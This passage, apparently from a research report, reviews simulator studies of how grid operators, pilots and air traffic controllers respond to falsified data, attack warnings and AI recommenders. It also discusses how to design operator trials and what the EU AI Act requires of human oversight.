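The experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest that a more useful remedy is to make alarms easy to check, for instance by showing the neighbouring company's reading next to the alarm. An operator who can check an alarm in seconds has less need to decide in advance whether it deserves attention.

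### Professionals with lying instruments

An operator who ignores a detector can still check the grid's own measurements, but has much less to rely on if an attacker has falsified them. Several teams have used simulators to study how professionals cope.

Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019, *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*) had two licensed nuclear operators run a simulated plant at Idaho National Laboratory for three days. The operators had 60 years of experience between them (Adams, 2019, presentation with the same title). The researchers analysed six scenarios in which the reactor was losing coolant. The displays were correct in two, and in the other four some indicators falsely showed normal conditions. The operators learned about the false displays only after the experiment.

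The operators and the plant's automatic safety systems kept the reactor core cool in every scenario. The operators' ratings of their workload and performance did not differ significantly between true and false displays. They noticed that some indicators looked wrong, and once joked that it could be a cyber attack, but they didn't need to find out. They explained that their job was to follow the procedures and keep the plant safe, and that diagnosis could wait until the plant was stable.

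This is encouraging, but it comes from one crew of two people, fewer than a real plant would have, so the lack of significant differences is very weak evidence that there were none. The scenarios with true displays came first, when the operators were struggling to find the right panels, so those scenarios may have felt harder than they otherwise would have. After the first day, the operators also stopped trying to diagnose the plant and just followed the procedures.

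Procedures that work whatever the cause, such as getting a reading from outside SCADA, carry over best from reactors to grids. Automatic protection carries over less well, because a reactor can shut down and still receive cooling, whereas grid operators are trying to prevent a shutdown. Protection relays automatically disconnect an overloaded line, but this can start a cascade.

Air traffic controllers work more like dispatchers, since they too manage a large system through a screen and can't pause it. Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, trained eight experienced Swedish controllers to recognise six kinds of attack. On the simulated screen, some aircraft ignored instructions, showed false altitudes or appeared twice. The controllers completed two scored 25-minute runs, one after a short briefing and the other after a training video. They earned up to 100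 points for a correct identification and lost 100 for a wrong or missing one, with adjustments for difficulty.

The average score rose from −391 to −199 after the video, and seven of the eight controllers improved, but none scored above zero in either run. No group practised without the video, so practice alone may explain some of the gain. The scores also excluded how well the controllers handled the traffic, so they can't show whether looking for attacks interfered with ordinary work. One controller said it is hard to stay vigilant for something that almost never happens, which applies equally to grid operators.

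Only one of these exercises, in 2006, tested dispatchers with false data both before and after training. After the 2003 blackout, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory asked vendors of training simulators how they prepared operators for faulty computer data. According to Kentucky Living's *New Tricks For Training Grid Watchdogs*, the vendors answered that nobody had ever requested such training. The laboratory and one vendor, AREVA T&D, then built scenarios with broken instruments and signals forged by hackers.

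Experienced operators from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest, worked one simulated shift before training on cyber threats and another after it. After the training, they found problems faster and were better at thinking of new courses of action, according to the laboratory's news release, *New system trains good grid operators with bad data* (2006). Their responses still varied widely.

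The release does not give the number of operators, any times or any error rates, and the first shift also served as practice for the second. Dagle (2006) said in *Using bad data to train good grid dispatchers* that the aim was to learn whether greater awareness helped operators better recognize and troubleshoot abnormal conditions. A full answer would also need some shifts in which all the data were sound, to see whether the trained operators began to reject good readings.

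### Whether to warn operators about false data

When a company suspects false data, warning its operators may make them stop believing good readings, but saying nothing may lead them to act on false ones. Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, measured both effects in a flight simulator.

The analysis covered the decisions of 21 pilots, each of whom flew an approach to Munich once with a warning and once without. In the warning, an air traffic controller said that a cyber attack might have compromised the aircraft's systems. Ten of the pilots faced a real attack on both flights. The attack made a navigation needle swing round as if the aircraft had already passed a radio beacon that was still eight nautical miles ahead. Pilots who relied on the needle would turn the aircraft too early.

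| Situation | Pilots who turned at the right time | Average workload rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no warning | 11 of 11 | 24 |
| No attack, false warning | 8 of 11 | 37 |
| Attack, no warning | 4 of 10 | 49 |
| Attack, correct warning | 7 of 10 | 42 |

The warning helped three more pilots out of ten when it was true and misled three out of eleven when it was false. If those differences are real and all wrong turns are equally serious, you can work out when such a warning does more good than harm. It raises the success rate by 30 percentage points in an attack and lowers it by 27 points otherwise, so the probability of an attack must be above

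27 / (27 + 30) = 47%

That standard is hard to meet for an event as rare as a cyber attack. The figure is very rough, because the sample was tiny and the warning did not have a statistically significant effect on decisions. The attack itself did have a significant effect. Inexperience doesn't explain that effect, because the pilots under attack had flown about 6,100 hours on average, compared with about 950 for the others.

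False warnings also drew attention away from the basic flight instruments. When there was no attack, the pilots spent about 60% of their measured viewing time on those instruments without a warning and 39% after a false one. On the flights without a warning, pilots under attack rated their trust in the aircraft's systems 3.95 out of 7, and the others rated it 5.49. A single warning made no measurable difference to trust, even when it was false, but the researchers expect that several false warnings would damage it.

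A false warning would probably do less harm in a control room than in a cockpit, because a dispatcher can normally phone the security analysts or a substation. The pilots couldn't ask what was wrong, since the air traffic controller told them that security reasons ruled out any further radio contact. But a dispatcher has thousands of readings to doubt, and a vague warning doesn't show which to check first.

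Distrust seems to spread furthest when people can't tell which part of a system is false. In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) had 30 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the landing system gave false vertical guidance but correct lateral guidance. Eight pilots worked out that only the vertical guidance was wrong and kept using the lateral guidance. Eleven couldn't identify the problem and abandoned the whole system for satellite or radar guidance. This was safe enough because they had other ways to land, but a dispatcher who rejects all SCADA data because of one false meter may have no comparable alternative.

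Suspicion can also come at the wrong time, as it did for the trainees in PowerRange. They knew an attack was coming, and at first they suspected one behind harmless equipment failures. When the attackers later disrupted devices in much the same way, the trainees did not immediately suspect an attack. In the first session, the management team had received a blackmail message from the attackers but didn't share it effectively with the other teams, and the IT and OT team kept treating the disruption as a technical fault. The message would have been more useful to them than their general expectation of an attack.

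The pilots in the Munich experiment also wanted to know which components the attack affected and what the consequences might be. For a dispatcher, a warning could name the doubtful readings, list the sources that still look sound, and give the time of the next update: "Flow readings from substation 12 may be false. The neighbouring company's meters use a separate link and show no sign of tampering. Next update at 14:30." Without an update time, a warning can leave operators distrusting a substation long after someone has repaired it.

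A narrow warning is risky if the attacker also controls a source that it lists as sound, because the operator will then trust that source more than before. The security analysts should therefore say how they know that a source is sound, or say that they haven't checked it.

A warning that is too broad can lead an operator to reject good readings, which may leave too few for state estimation. If an attacker falsifies the readings from one substation and the warning leads the operator to reject those from fifty, the attacker has caused a loss of view without breaking into the other 49.

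### False alarms that an attacker causes

An attacker can also undermine trust directly, by triggering false alarms until people ignore the detector. Smith and colleagues saw this happen with two aircraft safety systems. In one scenario, the collision-avoidance system kept warning pilots about aircraft that weren't there. Of the 30 pilots, 26 lowered its alert level, typically after four or five instructions to avoid a collision. Eleven of those 26 ended with the system on standby, where it gives no warnings. In another scenario, 12 pilots switched off a terrain warning that kept sounding falsely, and none of them would have trusted it later in the flight.

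Many of these pilots acted sensibly by the standard of rational discounting, because the alerts were false and obeying them meant sudden climbs and descents. But once the system was on standby, it could not have warned them of a real aircraft. Three pilots suspected that the collision alerts were false and still obeyed them, because they thought turning the system down was too risky.

On a grid, an intruder might provoke a detector with odd but harmless messages for weeks and begin the real attack after operators have muted it. None of these studies tested this on grid operators. The missed notices in PowerRange suggest it could work, since false alarms from an ordinary set-up may have been enough to cause them.

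An attacker who sets off alarms to make operators distrust a detector risks exposure, because each alarm leaves a trace. These alarms are technically correct, since someone is interfering with the network, but an operator who phones the substation and hears that the meter is fine will probably record them as false. The company would learn more by looking at the alarms together. If a detector normally raises 1.4 false alarms a day and they occur independently, ten in one day should happen by chance less than once in 1,000 years. Real false alarms tend to cluster, so maintenance or a failing meter is still a likely explanation, but someone should find the cause before anyone mutes the detector.

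Operators also need an option between full alarms and none. Half of the pilots left the collision-avoidance system in a mode that still pointed out nearby traffic but gave no instructions, and Smith and colleagues considered this a fair balance. A control room could similarly mute one substation's alarms for two hours, while still showing them on the screen and sending copies to the security analysts. The detector would keep collecting evidence, and an attacker who got one substation's alarms muted would gain little at the others.

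### Which error is commoner, and which is worse

Skilled people working with AI can err more often by trusting it too little than too much, the reverse of what the experiments on automation bias may suggest. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found this for one kind of decision in trivia tournaments, where 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. Each team gave its own answer, then saw two AI suggestions with reasons and confidence scores before giving a final answer. The teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities, while wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7%.

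By these figures, the rate of under-reliance was 2.3 times that of over-reliance. If the opportunities for both are equally common, over-reliance does more harm in total only if each instance is more than 2.3 times as harmful as an instance of under-reliance. In the tournament, the penalty for either error was ten points.

The same players showed a different pattern when they had to decide whether to let an AI teammate answer without them or mute it. Of their decisions to mute it, 73% came later than ideal, which is over-reliance. Only 18% came too early, which is under-reliance, but those were early by almost ten questions in a game of twenty. Over-reliance was therefore more common, but under-reliance was more severe. Trivia players face no attacker and no danger, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often dispatchers would make either mistake.

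Over-reliance is arguably worse than distrust in a control room, because an attacker can choose the moment when following the assistant's advice will do the most damage. A detector that misses an attack is even more dangerous, because nothing prompts anyone to look. If an operator ignores a true alarm, it stays on the list, where a colleague or security analyst may still notice it.

Ignoring a true alarm can cause the same loss as trusting a detector that misses an attack. Checking an alarm usually takes only a phone call, so failing to check a true alarm is a far more harmful mistake than checking a false one. But when the system recommends disconnecting customers based on readings that may be false, following the advice without checking it is the more harmful mistake. Training that simply tells operators to trust the system more, or less, would reduce one of these errors and increase the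 other.

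## Testing decision support with operators

Testing whether an assistant helps dispatchers during a cyber attack requires dispatchers to use it during a simulated attack. The closest published test of an AI recommender in a grid control room had one participant and included no attacks. A trial large enough to measure error rates would need more operators than most control rooms employ, so researchers also use simulated attacks, models of operators, students and industry exercises.

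### The detector, the interface and the decision

A company can test the detector, the interface, or operators using the whole system. Testing the detector on recorded data measures its recall and false-alarm rate. Testing the interface shows whether people can find and understand the output, for instance whether a dispatcher can tell which power line an alarm concerns. The company has to test operators using the whole system to learn whether their decisions improve.

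A better detector can even lead to worse decisions. Let c be the share of cases in which the system is right, k the share of right outputs that operators accept, and w the share of wrong outputs that they catch and correct. If rejecting a right output always leads to a wrong decision, then

share of right decisions = c × k + (1 − c) × w

The table compares two invented systems.

| | System A | System B |
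|---|---|---|
| System is right (c) | 95% | 85% |
| Operators accept a right output (k) | 80% | 95% |
| Operators correct a wrong output (w) | 20% | 60% |
| Right decisions | 77% | 90% |

System B has the weaker detector, but perhaps its display names the substation and shows an independent reading next to the advice. If operators get 80% of decisions right without aid, system A lowers their accuracy. A detector's published score gives some information about c but none about k or w.

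### PNNL's test of a recommender

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT), which recommends actions to prevent problems found by contingency analysis. An algorithm looks for steps from the grid's current state to a known stable one, and a neural network checks whether those steps would cause new violations. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested ACAT as an early prototype, at level 3 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness. Its developers had trained it on a single grid with a fixed layout.

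The test took place in PNNL's simulated control room, which has 16 consoles and a wall of 40 monitors. The participant ran the 118-bus test grid from two consoles. One stood in for the live SCADA system, and he could use the other to try out actions before taking them. He also had a paper operations manual. ACAT's advice appeared as text on a large screen, and he was free to ignore it.

*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper, also had one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and had real-time control room experience. Both papers describe three part-day sessions and report nearly identical trust ratings, so they probably describe the same man. Control room operators were hard to recruit during the COVID pandemic.

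He worked through seven scenarios both with and without ACAT, never seeing the same one twice in a day, and repeated three of them without it. All seven were ordinary contingencies with genuine data. In an easy one, the loss of a line on a lightly loaded grid raised voltages in one region. In the hard one, the grid was possibly one failure away from a blackout, and the contingency program couldn't find a solution. He had only the manual to work from, plus ACAT in one of the two runs.

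Completion time runs from the moment the problem appeared until he had carried out his plan. The action penalty measures how much he changed on the grid, because moving generation costs money and switching can damage equipment. The system penalty adds up how far equipment remained outside its limits, so zero means he solved the whole problem. The table gives the results on the live console, using his first run without ACAT.

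| Scenario | Seconds without / with ACAT | Action penalty without / with | System penalty without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage, north (easy) | 591 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 113 / 8 |
| High voltage, west (easy) | 462 / 103 | 77 / 296 | 0 / 0 |
| Overloaded lines, west (easy) | 417 / 630 | 568 / 491 | 0 / 0 |
| Lost transformer, south (medium) | 468 / 918 | 369 / 182 | 0 / 0 |
| Risk of voltage collapse, north (medium) | 605 / 721 | 448 / 592 | 0 / 0 |
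| Voltage collapse, west (medium) | 289 / 148 | 203 / 370 | 46 / 79 |
| Possible blackout, south (hard) | 560 / 746 | 565 / 876 | 0.9 / 0 |

He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios, and the researchers found no significant effect on time. He averaged 485 seconds without ACAT and 467 with it, but the zero in the first row has nothing to do with ACAT, because he remembered the solution from an earlier run and entered it at once. Excluding that scenario reverses the result, with averages of 467 seconds without ACAT and 544 with it.

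The action penalty was clearly higher with ACAT in four scenarios and clearly lower in two. The strongest evidence for ACAT comes from the lost-transformer scenario, where the operator's penalty was 369 on the first attempt, 182 with ACAT, and 285 when he later repeated the scenario without it. Practice alone wouldn't produce this pattern, and Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that ACAT objectively helped him in this scenario. But he often disregarded its advice, and neither paper reports how many recommendations he followed, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from ACAT.

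In the voltage-collapse scenario in the west, with ACAT available, he found a plan on the practice console that solved everything. On the live console he skipped one step, switching a reactor, because he was confident he didn't need it, and violations remained. Testing ACAT's recommendations without an operator would not have revealed this mistake.

### Workload, trust and the interview

A chest harness recorded his heartbeat. Mental effort tends to make the intervals between beats more regular, so a fall in their variation suggests a higher workload. One common measure is the standard deviation of the intervals:

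SDNN = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)]

Here xᵢ is the time between two beats, x̄ is the average and n is the number of intervals. Intervals of 780, 820, 800, 840 and 760 milliseconds give an SDNN of about 32 milliseconds. Intervals of 795, 805, 800, 810 and 790 milliseconds have the same average but an SDNN of about 8 milliseconds.

In his trials, the variation typically began at 35 to 50 milliseconds and dropped between the third and fifth minutes, slightly earlier when he had ACAT. All the heart measures pointed to more effort with ACAT in three scenarios, and to more effort without it in the lost-transformer scenario. The remaining scenarios had mixed results or too little data.

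After each trial he also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and one's own performance. On a scale from 0 to 5, most of his ratings averaged below 2 and differed little between the conditions. They differed most in the lost-transformer scenario, which he rated as more demanding with ACAT, although his heart data suggested the opposite. He rated his own performance 5 out of 5 every time, even in runs that left violations on the grid, so an operator's self-rating clearly can't replace checking the grid.

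The trust questionnaire covered reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment, each rated from 1 to 5. In five of the seven scenarios, the operator trusted ACAT less than his operating procedures on all five measures, with averages of 1.73 to 2.29 for ACAT and 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures. After the first scenario, he rated ACAT about as reliable, competent and understandable as the procedures. Those ratings fell quickly as he used it, while his ratings for faith and attachment started very low and rose slightly.

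The interviews explain much of this. ACAT identified places by bus number, but operators know substations by name, and he said interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it. ACAT too often recommended cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort and he never needed to do. It didn't suggest switching lines or starting idle power stations, which are common remedies. He also felt he hadn't used ACAT enough to know how reliable it was. He therefore had some good reasons not to rely on it.

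One participant can be enough to find faults like these. If a fault troubles a share p of operators, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nearly every dispatcher would have trouble with the bus numbers, so a single participant was very likely to reveal the problem. A problem that affects one dispatcher in five has a 20% chance of appearing in a test with one participant and an 89% chance with ten. Estimating how often operators follow bad advice takes far more people. Wenskovitch and colleagues planned a larger study with several engineers.

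### Measures for an attack trial

Unlike the ACAT study, a trial with false data has to account for whether the display is accurate, so it needs measures that distinguish the actual state of the grid from the state shown on screen.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Wrong outputs followed | Wrong outputs the operator acted on, divided by all wrong outputs shown |
| Right outputs rejected | Right outputs the operator rejected or ignored, divided by all right outputs shown |
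| Time to a safe state | Minutes from the start of the problem until the real grid is back within its limits and stays there |
| Harm to the grid | Energy that customers lost, and the size and duration of real overloads |
| Situation awareness | Share of questions answered correctly when the simulation freezes |

A trial should compare how often operators follow the system's wrong outputs with how often operators without the system make the same mistakes. If 40% follow a wrong recommendation and 25% of unaided operators make the same mistake, the recommendation accounts for only 15 percentage points. When the system misses an attack, there is no output to follow, so the trial should separately count how often operators also miss the attack.

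Some runs will end before the grid is safe. The researchers should record these as, for example, "not safe after 30 minutes" and keep them in the analysis. If they average only the successful runs, an assistant can look fast even when half its users fail to make the grid safe in time.

Harm is easiest to measure as undelivered energy. Cutting off 30 MW for 20 minutes deprives customers of 10 MWh, and if the overload existed only on the operator's screen, the whole cut was unnecessary. The action and system penalties from the ACAT study would also work if the software calculates them from the simulated grid's actual state rather than from readings the attacker has changed.

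To measure situation awareness, researchers can use a technique that Endsley developed. They stop the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blank the screens and ask questions. On the line with two false meters, an operator who reports a flow of 130 MW has read the screen correctly but is wrong about the line, which carries 100 MW. Researchers should therefore score answers against both the displayed flow and the actual flow. They should also ask what would happen if a neighbouring line tripped and which readings the operator doubts, because an operator who answers 130 MW but doubts the reading understands more than one who trusts it.

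Asking operators which readings they doubt also hints that some are false. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking the same questions in runs without an attack and leaving the question about doubt until the last freeze.

Greitzer and Podmore (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations*, assessed operators' awareness without interrupting them. They transcribed what the operators said to each other while restoring a simulated grid, and used the conversation to judge which level of awareness the operators had reached at each step. This method works only when operators talk. Greitzer and Podmore also warn against judging operators in hindsight, because information an investigator says they failed to notice may not have looked important at the time. In an attack trial, researchers should decide before the first run what evidence a dispatcher could reasonably find.

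### Crossing attacks with right, wrong and silent outputs

A trial should include cases where the system is right, wrong and silent, both during an attack and when there is none. The table gives examples for the line with a 120 MW limit.

| | System is right | System is wrong | System is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Warns that both meters may be false and suggests a phone call | Recommends moving 25 MW to relieve an overload that isn't real | Gives no warning while false readings hide a real overload |
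| No attack | Confirms that an overload is real and recommends moving generation | Blames an attack for a real overload | Stays quiet, correctly, while the operator handles an ordinary overload |

Operators would work through these cases with and without the system. In a third condition, which requires no participants, a program would carry out every recommendation and do nothing when the system makes none. If operators alone handle 70% of cases correctly, the system alone 85% and the two together 80%, operators do better with the system than without it, but worse than the program that always follows it. Breaking the results down by case would show where the operators' decisions were better or worse than the program's. For example, operators may correct the system's errors during attacks but reject its good advice the rest of the time.

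Greitzer and Podmore suggest testing expert and novice teams, each with and without the tool. They expect a good tool to help experts measurably and novices even more. In their experience, novices in a simulator tend to close a breaker to see what happens, while experts want to look further before acting. A tool could strengthen or weaken these habits.

No participant should face the same scenario twice, as the ACAT participant's instant solution shows. Researchers can move the problem to a different substation and change the numbers while keeping its structure. They also have to mix attacks with ordinary contingencies so that participants don't know which runs contain attacks, and explain everything afterwards. The simulator has to be believable too. Greitzer and Podmore found that when an operator's action blacked out a simulated grid for no obvious reason, the operator tended to blame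 the program. In an attack trial, an operator who blames odd readings on the simulator will not respond as they would in a real control room.

The trial has to contain far more attacks than a dispatcher would ever meet, so its overall average can be misleading. Suppose half the scenarios are attacks, and the system raises the share of correct responses from 50% to 80% in attacks but lowers it from 98% to 97% in ordinary work. The trial average rises from 74% to 88.5%. In a control room where one event in 1,000 is an attack, the average falls from about 98% to 97%. Per 1,000 events, the system prevents 0.3 errors in attacks and causes about 10 in ordinary work, so it is worth having only if an error during an attack does more than 33 times as much harm as an error in ordinary work.

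### How many operators

Suppose that 30% of operators follow a wrong recommendation when they see it alone, and 10% do so when an independent reading appears beside it. The number needed in each group to detect this difference is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of finding one that does, which statisticians call 80% power. With 10% and 30%,

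n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.04 ≈ 59

Other versions of the formula give slightly more, so the trial needs about 60 operators per group, or 120 in total. The transmission utility that worked with PNNL on cyber attack displays had 15 dispatchers. A trial that split them into groups of seven and eight would have less than a one in five chance of detecting the difference. Even if all 15 rejected a wrong recommendation, the true share of operators who would follow it could still be nearly 20%.

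Giving each dispatcher more scenarios helps less than it seems to, because a person who is careless once is likely to be careless again. If ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions, m decisions from each of n people are worth

nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, four decisions from each of 15 dispatchers are worth about 32. However many scenarios they work through, the total can never exceed 15 / 0.3 = 50. Two dispatchers who discuss the advice before acting also count as one decision.

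The trial needs fewer people if each person tries both displays, because each serves as their own comparison. It would then need roughly 37 to 64 people in all, depending on how far the people who err with one display also err with the other. But someone who has caught the assistant in one mistake will probably check it more carefully the next time, whichever display they use. Each operator therefore provides only one response of the kind most useful for measuring natural reliance, the response to the first wrong output.

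Smaller trials can still detect large effects. About 17 operators per group are enough to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 50%. Measuring completion times also takes fewer operators than counting errors. If the times have a standard deviation of four minutes, about 16 operators per group are enough to detect a four-minute difference. A single company could hardly recruit enough operators for even these trials, but three or four companies together could.

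### Simulated attacks

Simulation can supply the attacks for these tests, since companies rarely experience attacks and seldom share them. *Simulation of Multi-Stage Attack and Defense Mechanisms in Smart Grids* (Sen, Ivanov and colleagues, 2024) presents software that simulates power flows, control messages and an attacker moving through a company's networks. In one case, altered measurements around a substation hid a real overload. In another, a false 4 MW on one line made a different line appear to carry 109.4% of its limit. An operator trial would need to include both hidden and false overloads.

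Their simulated attacker can also change route when a simulated defender blocks the way. Detectors trained on these contests did better than detectors trained on attacks that no defender opposed. An operator trial also needs an attacker who reacts to what the operators do. When staff in Ukraine disabled the account the intruders were using, the intruders switched to another. A scripted attack might have ended there and made the response look successful.

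Sen and colleagues also used the simulation to test a decision support system that ranks countermeasures. For each kind of attack, it calculates a risk:

R = P × I / C

The model calculates risk from the probability of an attack, its impact and its cost to the attacker. For an attacker who intercepts messages in transit, countermeasures lowered the probability from 0.72 to 0.59 and the impact from 8 to 6.08, so the risk fell from 1.15 to 0.71. For network flooding, the risk fell from 0.75 to 0.04. These improvements follow from the values in the model and do not depend on whether operators read the recommendations. The researchers leave the role of human operators to future work.

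### Modelled operators

Backhaus, Bent and colleagues (2013), in *Cyber-Physical Security*, modelled the operator as well. Their circuit has a substation, a group of customers and a generator. Each minute, the operator can raise the substation's voltage by two percentage points, lower it by two or leave it alone. An intruder may have taken over a generator setting that also affects the voltage, but the operator doesn't know whether there is one. The operator tries to maximise

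R = −[(V₂ − 1)/ε]² − [(V₃ − 1)/ε]²

V₂ is the voltage at the customers and V₃ is the voltage at the generator, where 1 is normal. ε is the tolerated deviation, about 0.05. Voltages of 1.03 and 0.99 give a score of −0.40, and the best possible score is zero.

The modelled operator looks for an intruder by comparing his own actions with their effects, so he learns nothing unless he acts. If he raises the substation's voltage and the generator's voltage rises too, his memory moves towards +1. If the generator's voltage repeatedly moves the other way, his memory moves towards −1, which suggests that someone is working against him.

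An operator who chooses among three options each minute has more than 14 million ways to act over 15 minutes, and no person would consider them all. The model therefore uses level-k reasoning. A level-1 operator picks the best general policy against a simple attacker, a level-2 operator picks the best one against a level-1 attacker, and so on.

A model like this can compare far more grid designs than a group of dispatchers could, but its simulated operator gets tired, misreads a display or trusts an assistant too much only if someone programs it to. Backhaus and colleagues say that the players' memories should come from knowledge of the job or from experiments with people. The program that played the operator in tests of the Greek grid assistant had the same limitation. It could check whether the assistant asked for approval, but not whether a person would approve the wrong request.

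### Students

Students are easier to recruit than dispatchers, and Skitka's experiments on automation bias relied on them. Testing with students is a reasonable way to rule out poor displays, since if a student can't find the affected substation, the display is probably flawed. But it is a poor guide to how often dispatchers would follow wrong advice, because a dispatcher may recognise an implausible power flow from years of experience, or may be too used to the screen to question it.

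In *Augmenting and Advancing Cognitive Performance of Control Room Operators*, Srivastava, Basumallik and colleagues describe a project led by West Virginia University. They plan to test decision support and training first on students trained as operators and then on real operators. Their measures include eye tracking and skin conductance. Eye tracking would be particularly useful in an attack trial because it can distinguish an operator who never looked at the contrary reading from one who looked at it and dismissed it.

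### GridEx

Industry exercises reach far more organisations than a laboratory can. NERC's information-sharing centre, the E-ISAC, runs the largest in North America, GridEx, every two years. More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII on 18 and 19 November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). A discussion exercise followed on 20 November. SecurityWeek reports that participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose by 70%.

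Participants take part from their own workplaces. According to the SANS Institute, they receive a series of scripted events, exchange simulated messages and practise their procedures, while a team in the Washington area monitors the exercise and collects lessons.

NERC published those lessons on 2 March 2026 in a report that, according to the American Public Power Association, covers the scenario, participation figures and recommendations. The scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). One recommendation, quoted in ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*, is that military bases and the industry develop a shared understanding of the power supply that critical defence sites need. Another is to improve communication between reliability coordinators, who oversee the grid across whole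 regions, and the industry's coordinating council. Utility Dive reports that companies hesitate to stop drones over their equipment because US law treats drones like any other aircraft.

These lessons are useful for crisis planning, but they don't show how often operators believe a false reading or reject a true alarm. GridEx has no comparison group that faces the same events without a given tool. The participation figures only show how many organisations practised. An organisation can follow its communication plan perfectly while its dispatcher acts to relieve an overload that exists only in false data.

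GridEx could still provide the participants that a proper trial lacks. Some control rooms have played it on realistic simulators, and its manager, Jesse Sythe, used to build simulator scenarios for the exercise at a Connecticut control centre (Gate 15, 2026). Registration is open for GridEx IX in 2027. The organisers could ask for volunteers with simulators and give them all an assistant that makes one wrong recommendation. A randomly chosen half would also see an independent reading beside the recommendation. With one decision from each control room, distinguishing rates of 10% and 30% would take about 120 control rooms, roughly a third of the number of organisations in GridEx VIII. Not all of those organisations run a control room, and fewer have a suitable simulator, but 34 control rooms would be enough to distinguish 10% from 50%.

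## What the rules require of human oversight

Neither the EU's AI Act nor North America's reliability standards specify how an attack detector must show its output to a grid operator, or how to test whether operators use it well. The AI Act comes closest, because from December 2027 it will require high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight, and it explicitly mentions automation bias. However, many attack detectors may not count as high-risk. North American standards give operators broad authority to act, and from 2028 they will require companies to look for intruders inside their control networks. Voluntary guidance from December 2025 deals more directly with operators' skills and with what happens when the AI fails.

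### High-risk systems in electricity supply

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, and fewer on deployers, the companies that use them. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which Annex III lists by use, including as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to run. Its examples include water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls. Recitals explain a law and guide the courts, but they aren't binding.

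The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that the system counts as high-risk only if its user is a company that a national government has identified as critical under a separate EU directive. The law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that the rules therefore don't cover the same system at a company without that status. Small wind and solar farms like those attacked in Poland may well lack it.

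These guidelines aren't binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, and the authorities that enforce the Act will start from the Commission's interpretation.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. One reason was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's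 *AI Act* (2025).

Systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of a model, so a vendor that first sells a detector in November 2027 could still be selling it in 2030 without meeting those rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Detectors need retraining as grid conditions change, and the recital on the exemption doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a design change.

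Providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before it was amended, the Act required them to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. A European power company must therefore take measures to help its dispatchers understand a detector, but the Act sets no level of understanding they have to reach.

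### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
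- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The Act's point about automation bias applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision, as a dispatcher's assistant does. Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These requirements will be binding, but they are loosely worded. A provider could argue that a paragraph about automation bias in the manual is enough, though Skitka's experiments suggest that it would help only partly. Article 14 also doesn't expressly require evidence from outside the system, so an operator could have everything on the list and still be unable to tell that an assistant's advice rests on two falsified meters. A stop button is of limited use with an attack detector, because switching the detector off ends the warnings but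 not the attack.

The rules on testing leave similar gaps. Providers must test a high-risk system against measures and thresholds they have set in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions. They must also make it resilient to inputs designed to fool it, which would cover an attacker who adapts to the detector. But the Act sets no maximum false-alarm rate, and if the instructions give only an F1 score, the power company can't calculate how likely an alarm is to be real. The Act also doesn't expressly require a trial with operators, and for electricity systems the provider checks its own compliance without outside certification.

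### When a cybersecurity detector shapes dispatch

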